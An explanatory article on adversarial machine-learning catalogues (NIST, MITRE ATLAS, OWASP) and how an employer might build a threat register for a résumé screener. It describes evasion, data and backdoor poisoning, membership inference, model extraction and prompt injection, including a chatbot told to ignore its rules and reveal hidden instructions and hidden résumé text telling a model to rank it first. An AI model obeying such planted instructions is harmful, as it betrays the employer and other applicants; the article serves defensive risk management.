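# From adversarial machine learning taxonomies to AI security governance and lifecycle management

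## Attack catalogues and risk programmes

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defences against them. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's parameters until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. After deployment, the model makes predictions about new inputs. This reliance on data exposes machine-learning systems to attacks that ordinary software does not face. An attacker can tamper with the training examples, craft an input that the model will misjudge, or query the model until its outputs reveal something about the training data. Stolen passwords and server break-ins also threaten AI systems, but *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) leaves those threats to older cybersecurity taxonomies.

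This work, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an attack catalogue, a structured public list of attacks on AI systems with names, definitions and usually identifiers. Catalogues describe what an attacker does. The security officers, risk managers and auditors who run an organisation's risk programme mostly work from other documents, which set out who is responsible, which safeguards are in place and how somebody checks them. An organisation that wants to protect an AI system needs both kinds of document and has to connect them itself.

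A résumé-screening system, an example from a NIST draft, can illustrate the attacks. An employer feeds job applications to a model, which sorts them for a recruiter.

### The attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong output. Black and white stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misclassify the sign while a human driver can still read it. In the textbook version, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ to an input x such that f(x + δ) = t, where f is the model and t is the output the attacker wants. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute how to change the input. An attacker who can only submit inputs and see the outputs has to search by trial and error, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

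Attackers outside the laboratory often use much cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using any optimisation.

A poisoning attack happens during training. Targeted poisoning changes the model's predictions on a few chosen cases and leaves the rest alone. For example, someone might add invented records to an employer's past hiring data so that the model learns to favour one applicant. Availability poisoning degrades the whole model until it is useless. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker trains the model to react to a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, and later gives it inputs that contain the trigger. Model poisoning alters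 the model's parameters directly rather than through the training data.

Poisoning is hard to carry out because it requires some control over training. In the documented cases, attackers got that control because the systems kept learning from data that outsiders could send them. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from its conversations with users. They poisoned it within 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter, which learned from incoming mail. A résumé screener's exposure to poisoning therefore depends a good deal on whether the employer retrains it on incoming applications.

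Privacy attacks extract information that the model's owner did not mean to release. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a given record was in the training data, which could reveal, for example, that a named person once applied for a job with this employer. The simplest method uses the model's loss (a measure of its error), which tends to be lower on training examples than on new ones because training minimises it on those examples. The attacker computes the loss on the record and guesses "member" if it is below a threshold, usually the average loss on the training set. Data reconstruction recovers the contents of records, while property inference recovers facts about the training set as a whole, such as the share of applicants from one ethnic group.

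In model extraction, the attacker tries to copy the model itself. A rival vendor could submit thousands of invented résumés, record the scores and train a similar model on them. Vassilev and colleagues cite one proof that exact extraction is impossible and another that extracting even a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive, but they also cite researchers who stole models from several online prediction services, including logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks. A hardness proof covers only the worst case, so it doesn't show that a simple model is safe. The attacker may want the copy mainly because it makes evasion attacks against the original much easier to work out.

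Prompt injection is an attack on generative systems, especially large language models. These models receive their instructions and the material they are meant to process in one stream of text, so they can end up following instructions contained in the material. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes the prompt, for example telling a customer-service chatbot to ignore its rules and reveal its hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read later. For example, a job applicant could hide white text on the white background of a résumé, telling the model to rank the application first.

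Attacks with the same aim can have different names depending on the software they target. When a job applicant doctors a résumé to manipulate an employer's screening software, the attack is called evasion if the software is a classifier that scores résumés, and indirect prompt injection if it is a language model that follows an instruction hidden in the text.

### How NIST arranges them

NIST published its first taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the draft IR 8269, in October 2019. It sorted the field into attacks, defences and consequences. Its successor, NIST AI 100-2, has 2023 in its title but came out in January 2024. It replaced the 2019 scheme with a hierarchy of learning methods, lifecycle stages, and attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition keeps that hierarchy and adds authors from the US and UK governments' AI institutes. NIST plans further updates.

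Vassilev and colleagues first divide attacks by whether they target predictive AI, which classifies or estimates, or generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Within each type, they describe an attack by the stage at which it takes place and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The goals follow the traditional categories of computer security. An attacker may want to stop a system from working (an availability violation), make it work wrongly (integrity), or get secrets out of it (privacy). With generative systems, an attacker may also want to get around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model (misuse). Supply-chain attacks, in which the tampering happens at a supplier, have their own heading. "Privacy" here covers the confidentiality of the model as well as of people's data, so it includes model extraction.

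Attackers of predictive systems may have six capabilities: control of the training data, control of the model, control of the test data, control of the source code, query access to the model, and "label limit". The last is actually a restriction, where the attacker can submit training examples but cannot decide how they are labelled. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know everything about the system, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and can at most send queries. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them because they provide the hardest test of a defence.

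Each attack has an identifier, such as NISTAML.03 for privacy compromises and NISTAML.031 for model extraction. The index contains 23 distinct attack identifiers, five of which appear under both predictive and generative AI. The numbering looks hierarchical, but some attacks belong to several categories. Direct prompt injection, for example, is numbered NISTAML.018, as if it were only an availability attack, but is listed under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning has three numbers (.011, .026 and .051), depending on whether it affects availability, affects integrity or comes through the supply chain. Because several entries can share a name, an entry copied into another list needs its number as well.

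The 2025 edition also discusses mitigations for each class, including how weak many of them are. Researchers have repeatedly published defences against evasion that others broke soon afterwards; one group circumvented 13 of them with attacks tailored to each.

### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains the other large catalogue, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older knowledge base of conventional intrusions. According to MITRE, the name ATLAS dates from version 2.0, which Microsoft and several security companies helped to produce in the spring of 2021.

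ATLAS consists of tactics, techniques, mitigations and case studies. A tactic is an attacker's goal at one point of an operation, and a technique is a way of achieving it. A mitigation prevents or detects a technique. Case studies describe particular attacks, technique by technique. MITRE (2023) cites one in which attackers deceived the facial recognition system of a foreign tax authority, with losses of more than $77 million.

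Version 2026.07 of the data file behind MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) contains 16 tactics. Fourteen of them, including Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Exfiltration, refer to a matching tactic in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, have no counterpart there. ATLAS therefore mostly describes ordinary intrusions that involve an AI system at some point, whereas the NIST taxonomy concentrates on the moment when the attacker exploits the model.

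The doctored résumé is a single entry in the NIST taxonomy, but in ATLAS it could be a sequence of steps. The attacker would find out which openly published model the screening product builds on and download it (technique AML.T0002, Acquire Public AI Artifacts). They would then set it up as a stand-in for the real system (AML.T0005, Create Proxy AI Model), test versions of the résumé on it until one succeeds (AML.T0043, Craft Adversarial Data), and only then apply for the job. The sequence shows a defender several places to intervene, although the employer cannot see the trials on the attacker's own computer.

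Since 2025 every technique has also had a maturity label. In MITRE's *Updates* (2025), "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. "Demonstrated" means that it has worked against a realistic system, and "Realized" means that real attackers have used it. For example, acquiring public AI artifacts is Realized, while searching journals and conference proceedings for details of the victim's models is only Feasible.

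ATLAS is growing quickly. In September 2025 it held 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, has since reported 170 techniques, 35 mitigations and 57 case studies, citing ATLAS. The 170 probably includes sub-techniques, in which case the comparable earlier total is 112. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and that much of the new material concerns language models and agents (AI systems that act with little human oversight).

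OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit whose volunteers have long published a list of the ten most serious security risks in web applications, and now publish similar lists for AI. The 2025 list for applications built on large language models ranks prompt injection (LLM01) first, disclosure of sensitive information second, and data and model poisoning fourth. Separate lists cover machine learning in general and AI agents. Each entry gives a description, some attack scenarios and advice on prevention, in a few pages that a software developer can read quickly. The lists are looser than the other catalogues because they include risks that are not attacks. "Excessive agency", for example, is a design fault in which a system has more permissions than its task requires, and "misinformation" can occur without an attacker.

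### Risk programmes

A risk programme is the ongoing work by which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, judges how much it matters and acts on it. Three terms recur in it. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that a manager can assign to someone and an auditor can check. Examples include a rule that two people must approve any change to the training data, and the software that enforces that rule. A risk owner is the person who is accountable for a particular risk and has the authority to act on it. A management system is the standing set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews through which an organisation makes and corrects such decisions; the term does not refer to software. The international standard for an AI management system is ISO/IEC 42001.

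In January 2023 NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- **Govern**: the organisation sets policies, assigns responsibilities and makes people accountable. NIST regards this function as running through the other three.
- **Map**: it establishes what the system is for, who uses it and whom it affects, and identifies the risks in that setting.
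- **Measure**: it analyses, tests and tracks the risks it has identified.
- **Manage**: it ranks the risks, decides how to treat each one, and prepares for incidents.

For the résumé screener, Govern would include naming the executive responsible for it, and Map would include recording that its errors harm rejected applicants. NIST lists more detailed outcomes under each function. Measure 2.7, for example, is that the organisation has evaluated and documented the system's security and resilience, but it does not specify which attacks the employer should test for.

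The NIST taxonomy has the complementary gap of not recommending how much risk is acceptable, because Vassilev and colleagues hold that this depends on the application. They take their concepts of security, resilience and robustness from the framework, and describe risk as depending on how far an event threatens an entity and how severe the outcome would be.

The controls come from a third NIST document, Special Publication 800-53, which is a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems of every kind. The catalogue is now in its fifth revision and has more than a thousand entries in 20 families, counting optional enhancements. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies choose to. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, defines baselines, which are the sets of controls NIST expects for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Another, SP 800-53A, gives assessors a procedure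 for checking each control. NIST is now preparing control overlays that adapt the catalogue to AI.

An entry from the NIST taxonomy and a control from SP 800-53 contain different kinds of information, though both have a code, a title and a paragraph of text.

| | NISTAML.024, Targeted Poisoning | SI-7, Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | An attacker who controls some of the training data | The organisation responsible for the system |
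| What they do | Change the model's predictions on a small number of chosen samples | Use verification tools to detect unauthorised changes, and take set actions on finding one |
| What the organisation fills in | Nothing | Which software, firmware and information the tools cover, and which actions follow |
| How anyone tests it | A researcher runs the attack and measures how often it succeeds | An assessor examines records, interviews staff and tries the tools |

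To use SI-7 for the résumé screener, the employer would name the training records in the control's blank, store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved version, and have somebody check the records against it before each round of training. This would detect changes that an intruder or a clerk made to the stored file after its approval. It would miss a poisoned application submitted through the ordinary web form, because nobody made an unauthorised change. For targeted poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues suggest access controls, data cleaning and validation, and records of where each item came from, though they call the attack "notoriously challenging to defend against".

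## What an attack catalogue leaves for the organisation to decide

In the NIST taxonomy, the hidden white text in a résumé comes under Indirect Prompt Injection, NISTAML.015. A risk manager who looks up the entry learns how the attack works, that it targets generative systems, that it can harm their availability, integrity or privacy, and which mitigations researchers have proposed. The manager still cannot tell from this what the employer should do. At least seven questions remain:

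- Does the attack apply to this system? Hidden instructions would do nothing to a classifier that scores a few fixed fields, such as years of experience. The employer may have to ask the vendor which kind it bought.
- At which stage should the employer act? The attack succeeds after deployment, when the model reads the résumé. The employer could act well before that, for example by choosing a different product or by adding a step that removes invisible text from every file.
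- Who owns the risk? Recruiters use the screener, the IT department connected it to the application form, and a vendor supplies the model. Each might assume that one of the others is dealing with the attack.
- Which control answers it? *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of language models in hiring systems, mentions several proposed defences. Developers can mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from its instructions, train the model to give some instructions priority over others, or filter what goes in and comes out. An employer that rents its model cannot retrain it, so it would have to ask the vendor for that defence.
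- What would show that the control works? A line in a configuration file shows that somebody installed a filter. To find out whether the filter stops anything, somebody has to run doctored résumés through it, having decided beforehand how many may get past.
- How likely is the attack, and what would it cost? Any applicant can try it for free. The employer might lose an hour on a pointless interview or, if many applicants do it, end up with a useless ranking.
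- What should people do when it happens? Somebody has to decide whether to switch the screener off, whether to rank earlier applications again, and what to tell the applicants it rejected.

Whether an instruction is an attack sometimes depends on the organisation. Suppose somebody inside the company tells the screener to waive a mandatory qualification and shortlist a particular candidate. *Can AI Judge You?* points out that this is an attack if an ordinary evaluator does it and a valid exception to policy if an authenticated administrator does. The wording is the same in both cases, so classifying the instruction requires the employer's own rules about who may do what, which no catalogue contains.

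### Cisco's assessment

In an appendix to the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, published in December 2025, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) compare the main catalogues and frameworks. They praise the NIST taxonomy for its consistent definitions but find that it is mainly technical, with "less emphasis on operationalization, governance, and lifecycle management". They find that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework covers governance but lacks the detailed list of threats that security staff need for threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how) and for responding to attacks. They also say that ATLAS does not prescribe controls or governance practices, although it does list mitigations, and that the OWASP lists are difficult to turn into controls.

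The report also contains a table that rates each document "Yes", "Partial" or "No" on seven dimensions. The NIST taxonomy gets "Yes" for lifecycle scope and "Partial" for the other six. ATLAS and the OWASP lists get "Partial" for lifecycle scope. The taxonomy's "Yes" seems to contradict the appendix, which treats lifecycle management as one of the taxonomy's weak points.

The two verdicts are compatible because labelling the stage of an attack is different from managing a lifecycle. The stage labels that Vassilev and colleagues give each attack are enough for lifecycle scope, but to manage a lifecycle, an organisation has to assign someone a task at each stage and hold the system back until that task is done. For the résumé screener, the organisation might have a data engineer check the records before training, a tester try hidden instructions before launch, and the risk owner approve the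 system again whenever the vendor updates the model.

An attack's label does not even show where to intervene. *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur et al., 2023) gives the example of a backdoor planted through poisoned data. The attacker acts while the organisation is collecting data. The defender has to catch the poisoned data then or during model development, but the wrong outputs appear only in production, where a different team may see them. An organisation that assigned the attack only to the team working on one stage could easily miss it.

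Cisco has a stake in this comparison. It sells AI security, its own staff wrote the report, and its framework is the only one in the table to get "Yes" on all seven dimensions. Two of the NIST taxonomy's six authors, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson, were also Cisco staff. The table's rows concern coverage, such as whether a framework includes harmful content, supply chains or systems of several agents. None of them measures whether a framework helps an organisation to name an owner, choose a control or collect evidence, so full marks don't show that Cisco has solved that problem. Chang and colleagues place the catalogue of controls to go with their attack taxonomy in a section on their vision for future standards.

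Their description of what is missing is easier to trust than their scores, because anyone can check it against the documents. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) makes a similar criticism, describing the AI Risk Management Framework and the machine-learning security principles of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as "primarily normative". They set expectations but contain no mechanism for producing the same security verdict each time from verifiable records, such as a log or a signed approval. The paper also offers its own framework as the remedy, so here too there is an incentive to stress the gap.

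### An omission by design

NIST's account of the taxonomy's purpose answers much of this criticism. Vassilev and colleagues say they want to give the field a common language for later standards and "future practice guides" on AI security. They call their terms and definitions a starting point and say the list is not meant to be exhaustive. Chang and colleagues cite that remark as a limitation, but it describes the document's intended scope.

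There is a good case for a catalogue that defines attacks without naming owners or requiring controls. A bank that trains its own models and an employer that rents a résumé screener can both use the entry for indirect prompt injection. If the entry named an owner or required a particular control, it would probably be wrong for one of them. It would also go out of date whenever the required defence failed, which happens often in this field. A definition of the attack can remain accurate when defences fail, and it lets people who disagree about what to do agree on what they are discussing.

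On the other hand, Vassilev and colleagues include people responsible for governing AI systems in their primary audience. Those readers need owners, controls and evidence, which they have to find elsewhere. The reply also depends on the later guides existing, and NIST is still preparing its control overlays for AI, so for now an organisation has to do much of the work itself. Leaving these matters out of the taxonomy was not a mistake, but somebody still has to make the seven decisions.

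### Evidence from practitioners

The omission matters because organisations do not find these decisions easy to make on their own. The most detailed studies of how practitioners deal with attacks on machine learning date from 2020 to 2023, so they are a better guide to practice in those years than to practice now.

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure at each of 28 organisations, on behalf of Microsoft. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields where one might expect better-than-average security, such as finance, healthcare, government and cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and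 wanted guidance. (The article's introduction instead gives 25 of 28.) Only five of the 28 claimed a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning.

Kumar and colleagues then listed 12 things that were missing. One was a searchable catalogue of attacks, preferably an extension of ATT&CK, a role ATLAS has since filled. So they saw a catalogue as a small part of what organisations needed. The other items included ways to test models, logs that would let an analyst trace an attack, severity scores, incident response plans and methods for investigating a compromised model. These roughly match the questions about evidence, likelihood and response that a risk manager still faces after reading a catalogue entry.

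Ownership was unclear in many of the organisations studied. Kumar and colleagues found that organisations tended to push responsibility onto their suppliers. One respondent, who used machine learning as a service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine learning libraries had already been hardened against attack, as they would expect of other software from large companies.

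Mink and colleagues looked more closely at why defences were missing. They interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers, recruited on Upwork, a website for freelancers, through an advertisement that did not mention security. Nearly half did not know of adversarial machine learning, and all but one had never implemented a defence against it. "There's no person as such, responsible for the security," said one. Others thought the job belonged to the web developers, the IT staff or the owner of the company. Only one reported a dedicated team. Data scientists often did not know how their colleagues had collected or cleaned the data, and several had no contact with their company's security specialists. The interviews show how these problems arise, but the sample is too small, and too dependent on one website, to give a reliable estimate of how common they are.

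Mink and colleagues' participants also had little evidence that their models could withstand an attack. They routinely measured accuracy, but only one had proactively evaluated a model for adversarial risks and none monitored a deployed model for attacks. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break the model with any input they liked. This might turn up crude evasion but would probably miss more carefully calculated attacks, and it would not show whether the model leaks its training data.

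#### Which attacks applied

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), provides the best evidence that an organisation cannot simply adopt a whole catalogue. Between April and July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who worked directly with AI models or data. They asked each person to choose one project and say whether outsiders could see or change its training data, submit inputs, see outputs, or obtain the model itself. They then compared the answers with the access each kind of attack requires.

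| Attack | Respondents whose system gave outsiders the necessary access |
|---|---|
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | 4.1% |
| Backdoor through the training data | 4.7% |
| Evasion without access to the model | 34.6% |
| Model extraction | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | 37.3% |

Each attack was possible in some of the systems, but not in most of them. A quarter of the respondents gave outsiders no access of any kind. The percentages are probably somewhat low, because another quarter left at least one of the access questions unanswered. The survey also counted only access by outsiders, and a malicious employee or client might have more access.

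Even outsiders with the right kind of access might not have had enough of it. Most of the published attacks that work without access to the model needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. About 15% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about the same number set no limit. The résumé screener is probably at the strict end, because an applicant can submit a few versions of a résumé at most and sees only whether an invitation arrives. That is too little for a trial-and-error search. Hidden instructions are more practical for that applicant, since they may work at the first attempt.

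A manager also cannot settle the matter by asking whether outsiders can access the training data. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 71.6% of respondents said outsiders could not, but only 47.1% of those respondents used no public data. The others for whom figures are available used at least some, and an attacker might tamper with public data at its source before the company collects it. In the whole sample, 48.1% further trained a third-party model, which could already contain a backdoor.

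In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) found this kind of misjudgement when they asked 139 practitioners to rate the relevance of several attacks from short descriptions and explain their ratings. The most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that no outsider could reach the data. Some practitioners dismissed evasion because their training data was high quality, although evasion does not involve the training data. The researchers also included an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes a model that nobody has trained yet. Respondents rated it as clearly less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still very concerned about it.

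One of Mink and colleagues' participants worked for a company whose customers could query its models over the internet, but believed that an attacker would need to break into the company's internal systems to use adversarial examples. Access to the public interface would probably have been enough. A catalogue of attackers' capabilities could correct this mistake, but only if somebody compared it with the actual system. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) reports the same problem at smaller companies. Researchers interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems. Most lacked an adequate understanding of how to secure machine learning in production.

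#### How often attacks happened

The 2022 survey is also one of the few sources on how often practitioners encountered attacks. Of the 139 respondents, 24 (17.3%) said somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems. When Grosse and colleagues asked for details, only five people described something that counted as adversarial machine learning. Other answers were too vague to classify or described ordinary intrusions, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

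Three of the five cases described evasion. In one, a respondent reported that job seekers used spam to improve their chances, which is close to the risk facing the employer with the résumé screener. The other two involved image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, which the respondents doubted anyone had caused on purpose. The last two cases were poisoning. In one, workers at a partner company who feared automation would replace them had stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data.

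Five cases are too few to estimate frequency, and companies that do not monitor their models would miss many attacks. Still, the answers suggest why a risk manager might find the last questions on the list hard. The manager has hardly any incident data to judge likelihood from, and may not be able to tell whether an incident was an attack or a fault.

#### More recent evidence

There is less evidence for 2025 and 2026. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, recruiting some of them at a conference in 2023. Respondents who had studied or worked in security were more likely to be concerned about attacks on machine learning (p = 0.017 for education and 0.035 for work experience), but the researchers found no significant association for those who had studied or worked in machine learning.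 This fits Mink and colleagues' description of model builders who see security as outside their field, but with only 12 respondents, the result could have changed if a couple of them had answered differently.

Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 Cisco survey in which 29% of companies said they were fully equipped against AI threats. The companies were rating themselves, Cisco sells protection, and the figure does not show what the other 71% lacked. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, where staff watch for and respond to intrusions. It covers how they use language models in their work, so it is at best indirect evidence of how organisations protect AI systems. These three sources do not establish whether practice has improved since 2023.

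### Other explanations

The studies show that many organisations had not made these decisions, but they do not show that a missing link between catalogues and risk programmes was the reason. Organisations may instead have lacked effective defences, staff or any incentive to act. The main surveys and interviews also took place before the January 2024 edition of the NIST taxonomy and the current edition of March 2025, so they cannot show how practitioners cope with either.

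All 28 organisations that Kumar and colleagues studied said that securing AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst was far more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, and said that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic". Mink and colleagues heard that projects had no time for defences and that customers did not ask for them. A participant who worked for a defence contractor thought that adequate protection would take three or four specialists, at a cost of millions of dollars a year. Some defences reduce accuracy, and another participant, who built financial models, said that the bank would not accept any loss.

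Some of this neglect may have been reasonable. About half of the respondents to the 2022 survey rated the likelihood of an attack in the following year as low or very low. Grosse and colleagues also found that organisations had more safeguards if they had already experienced a circumvention, expected to become a target or had used AI for longer. Organisation size made no significant difference. This pattern is consistent with organisations spending money on defences mostly when they see a reason to. Organisations with more safeguards may also notice more attacks, and a survey taken at one moment cannot separate the two explanations.

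Mapping attacks to controls does not create defences that researchers have yet to invent. An organisation can link targeted poisoning to a control, name an owner and set a review date, and the attack will still be hard to stop. Organisations are unprotected against such attacks more because good defences are lacking than because the mapping is poor, and a risk programme can mainly make sure that somebody knows about the gap.

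But the explanations overlap. When Mink and colleagues asked participants how they would defend a model, many said they would look for a ready-made software package, but none knew of one. Three years earlier, Kumar and colleagues had named several free tools for testing models against attacks. So the apparent lack of tools was partly a failure to get existing tools to the people who needed them. Organisations can also fix undefined responsibility without new research. Naming a risk owner costs little, though the owner will then need time and money.

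Requirements might also supply some of the missing incentive. Mink and colleagues' participants said they mostly learned what their projects, compliance training or degrees required, which hardly ever included adversarial machine learning. Only the defence contractor remembered it as an explicit part of an assigned task. If a customer's contract or an auditor's checklist required a test for hidden instructions in résumés, somebody would have to budget for it. Turning catalogue entries into requirements could therefore change what organisations do as well as what they know, although some would no doubt do only enough to satisfy the auditor.

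None of these studies compared how well similar organisations withstand attacks when they do and do not connect those attacks to owners, controls and tests, so they cannot show how much the translation helps. The case for doing it is instead that the decisions get made by default if nobody makes them. An employer that never asks who owns the risk of doctored résumés has in effect accepted that risk, and will probably learn of it when a recruiter finds that the top-ranked candidate cannot do the job.

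## Choosing the attacks that apply to a system

An organisation's first task is to cut the catalogue down to a threat register, its own list of the attacks that apply to a particular system. Each entry will eventually need a lifecycle stage, an owner, controls, evidence and a rating, but at first it needs only the attack and the reason for including it. An attack belongs on the register if somebody could get the access it requires to the data, the model or its outputs, and this is nearly always the reason for including it.

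### From catalogue to register

The work has five steps:

1. Draw the system and its data flows, from the source of the training data to whatever happens to the outputs. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, provide a general diagram to start from. It has a training environment and an operating environment, with data from daily use flowing back into further training.
2. Write down who controls the model, the data and the interface, including suppliers and customers as well as staff.
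3. List the access that each of these people has, or that somebody who stole their password would have. The six capabilities in the NIST taxonomy work as a checklist. Vassilev and colleagues point out that being able to read the training data or the parameters can also matter, because it makes stronger attacks possible.
4. Compare this list with what each attack requires, and keep every attack that the access makes possible. For predictive AI, Vassilev and colleagues have a diagram that links each attack to the capabilities it needs. An unlikely attack stays on the register for now, because judging likelihood is a separate job.
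5. Write down why the other entries were dropped, as a fact that somebody can check. "Applicants never see a score" is a usable reason, whereas "not relevant" is not.

People are most likely to skip writing down the reasons, but the organisation can use them to decide which entries to reconsider when the system changes. If the employer starts sending applicants their scores, it needs to reconsider every entry it dropped because applicants never saw them. A colleague can also check the written reasons for mistakes, such as dismissing evasion because the training data is good, which some practitioners did in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues.

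### The résumé screener

The example comes from NIST's (2026) annotated outline for a January workshop on its control overlays. In use case B, an employer uses predictive AI to scan résumés, predict which candidates will succeed and automate the first round of screening. The employer updates the model after successful or unsuccessful interviews and hires. The input comes from the public, and the model may run on the employer's premises or at a cloud provider.

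NIST describes the system in three sentences and does not say which attacks apply to it, so an employer has to fill in the details. Suppose a vendor hosts the model and keeps a separate copy for this employer. Applicants upload résumés through a web form, and recruiters see a score for each one. Interviewers record how each interview went. Twice a year, the employer sends these outcomes and the résumés to the vendor, which uses them to train the model further.

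Applicants control the model's input because they write the résumés. If they reach an interview, their résumé also goes into the next training set. Interviewers decide the outcome recorded with each of those résumés, so they control part of the training data and its labels. Recruiters have query access because they can put a résumé through the form and read its score. The vendor controls the parameters and the source code.

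The updates add a lot to the risk. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input. Few people would control both in a screener that never learned from its own results, but here an interviewer and a friend could do so together. The interviewer could give glowing reports to candidates whose résumés contain an unusual phrase, and after the next update the friend could apply with a résumé that contains the same phrase.

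Of the 23 identifiers in the NIST taxonomy, 15 appear under predictive AI. The access described above makes eight of these possible. Several need much the same access, so the employer can fit them on five lines:

| Attack | Who could do it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion (NISTAML.022) | An applicant | Words a weak application so that it gets a high score |
| Targeted Poisoning (NISTAML.024), with Clean-label Poisoning (.012) and Data Poisoning (.013) | An interviewer or, with less control, an applicant who reaches an interview | Falsifies outcomes so that the next update favours a chosen candidate |
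| Backdoor Poisoning (NISTAML.023), with Clean-label Backdoor (.021) | An interviewer working with later applicants | Teaches the model to reward an odd phrase, which the later applicants use |
| Membership Inference (NISTAML.033) | A recruiter, or somebody with a recruiter's password | Submits a person's old résumé and judges from the score whether the model trained on it |
| Model Poisoning (NISTAML.051) | The vendor, one of its suppliers, or an intruder at either | Alters the parameters before the employer uses the model |

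"Clean-label" means that the attacker cannot choose the labels, as is the case for an applicant. Some of these lines may matter very little. For example, a recruiter who can already open old applications would learn nothing from membership inference. That is a reason to rank the attack low but keep it on the list, because someone who stole the recruiter's password might not be able to open those files and could still learn something from the attack.

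The employer drops the other seven predictive entries, with these reasons:

- Black-box Evasion (.025): an applicant gets only one yes or no per application. Ordinary evasion stays on the register because it does not depend on queries. An applicant can stuff a résumé with keywords, or tune it on a substitute model and hope that the result transfers.
- Model Extraction (.031), Reconstruction (.032) and Property Inference (.034): these generally take many queries, and a recruiter would have to push a conspicuous number of invented applications through the form. Membership inference may need only one score per person.
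- Energy-latency (.014), in which an input makes the model waste computing time: the form cuts every résumé to a fixed length, and the model does about the same amount of work on each. The employer would have to confirm this with the vendor.
- Model Poisoning (.011 and .026): only the vendor can change the parameters, and .051 already covers that.

The last of these reasons would no longer hold if the employer ran the model on its own servers, because the employer's administrators could then alter the parameters. Both entries would need to go back on the register. NIST puts the on-premises and cloud versions in the same use case, but an employer needs to know which one it has.

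The remaining eight identifiers appear only under generative AI. NIST classes the screener as predictive, but Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models can also do predictive tasks, and a vendor could well use a language model to read the résumés. Indirect Prompt Injection (NISTAML.015) would then apply, so the employer should keep it as a provisional sixth line until the vendor has said in writing what reads the résumés.

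This method relies on the catalogue being right about what each attack requires. Researchers keep finding ways to attack with less access, so an attack that was rightly dropped this year may become possible next year. The method also relies on the employer's account of its own system, which may be out of date or wrong. When in doubt, it is better to keep an entry, because an attack that is wrongly dropped gets no owner, control or test, and reviewing an unnecessary entry takes only a little time at the ranking stage.

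### What a single catalogue leaves out

So far the employer has used only the NIST taxonomy, and it cannot select an attack that the taxonomy does not contain. Kiribuchi and colleagues, who work at Japan's AI Safety Institute and the agency that hosts it, sorted the known attacks into eleven types and looked for the counterparts of each in NIST and ATLAS. They found several gaps:

| Attack | NIST counterpart | ATLAS counterpart |
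|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning | None | None |
| Code injection | None | Unsafe ML Artifacts (AML.T0011.000), Inject Payload (AML.T0018.001) |
| Prompt stealing | Data Extraction (.038) | None |
| Attribute inference | Reconstruction (.032) | None |
| Property inference | Property Inference (.034) | None |
| Rowhammer | Model Extraction (.031) | None |

Adversarial fine-tuning is further training that makes a model behave worse, for example by removing its safeguards. Attribute inference recovers sensitive facts about people in the training data. Rowhammer is a hardware attack in which repeatedly accessing one row of a memory chip flips bits in neighbouring rows.

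Most of this makes little difference to the résumé screener. The employer has in effect already covered harmful fine-tuning, since falsified interview outcomes would do their damage during a model update. Code injection deserves more attention because a model file can contain code that runs when somebody loads it, and an employer with an on-premises model would load that file on its own servers.

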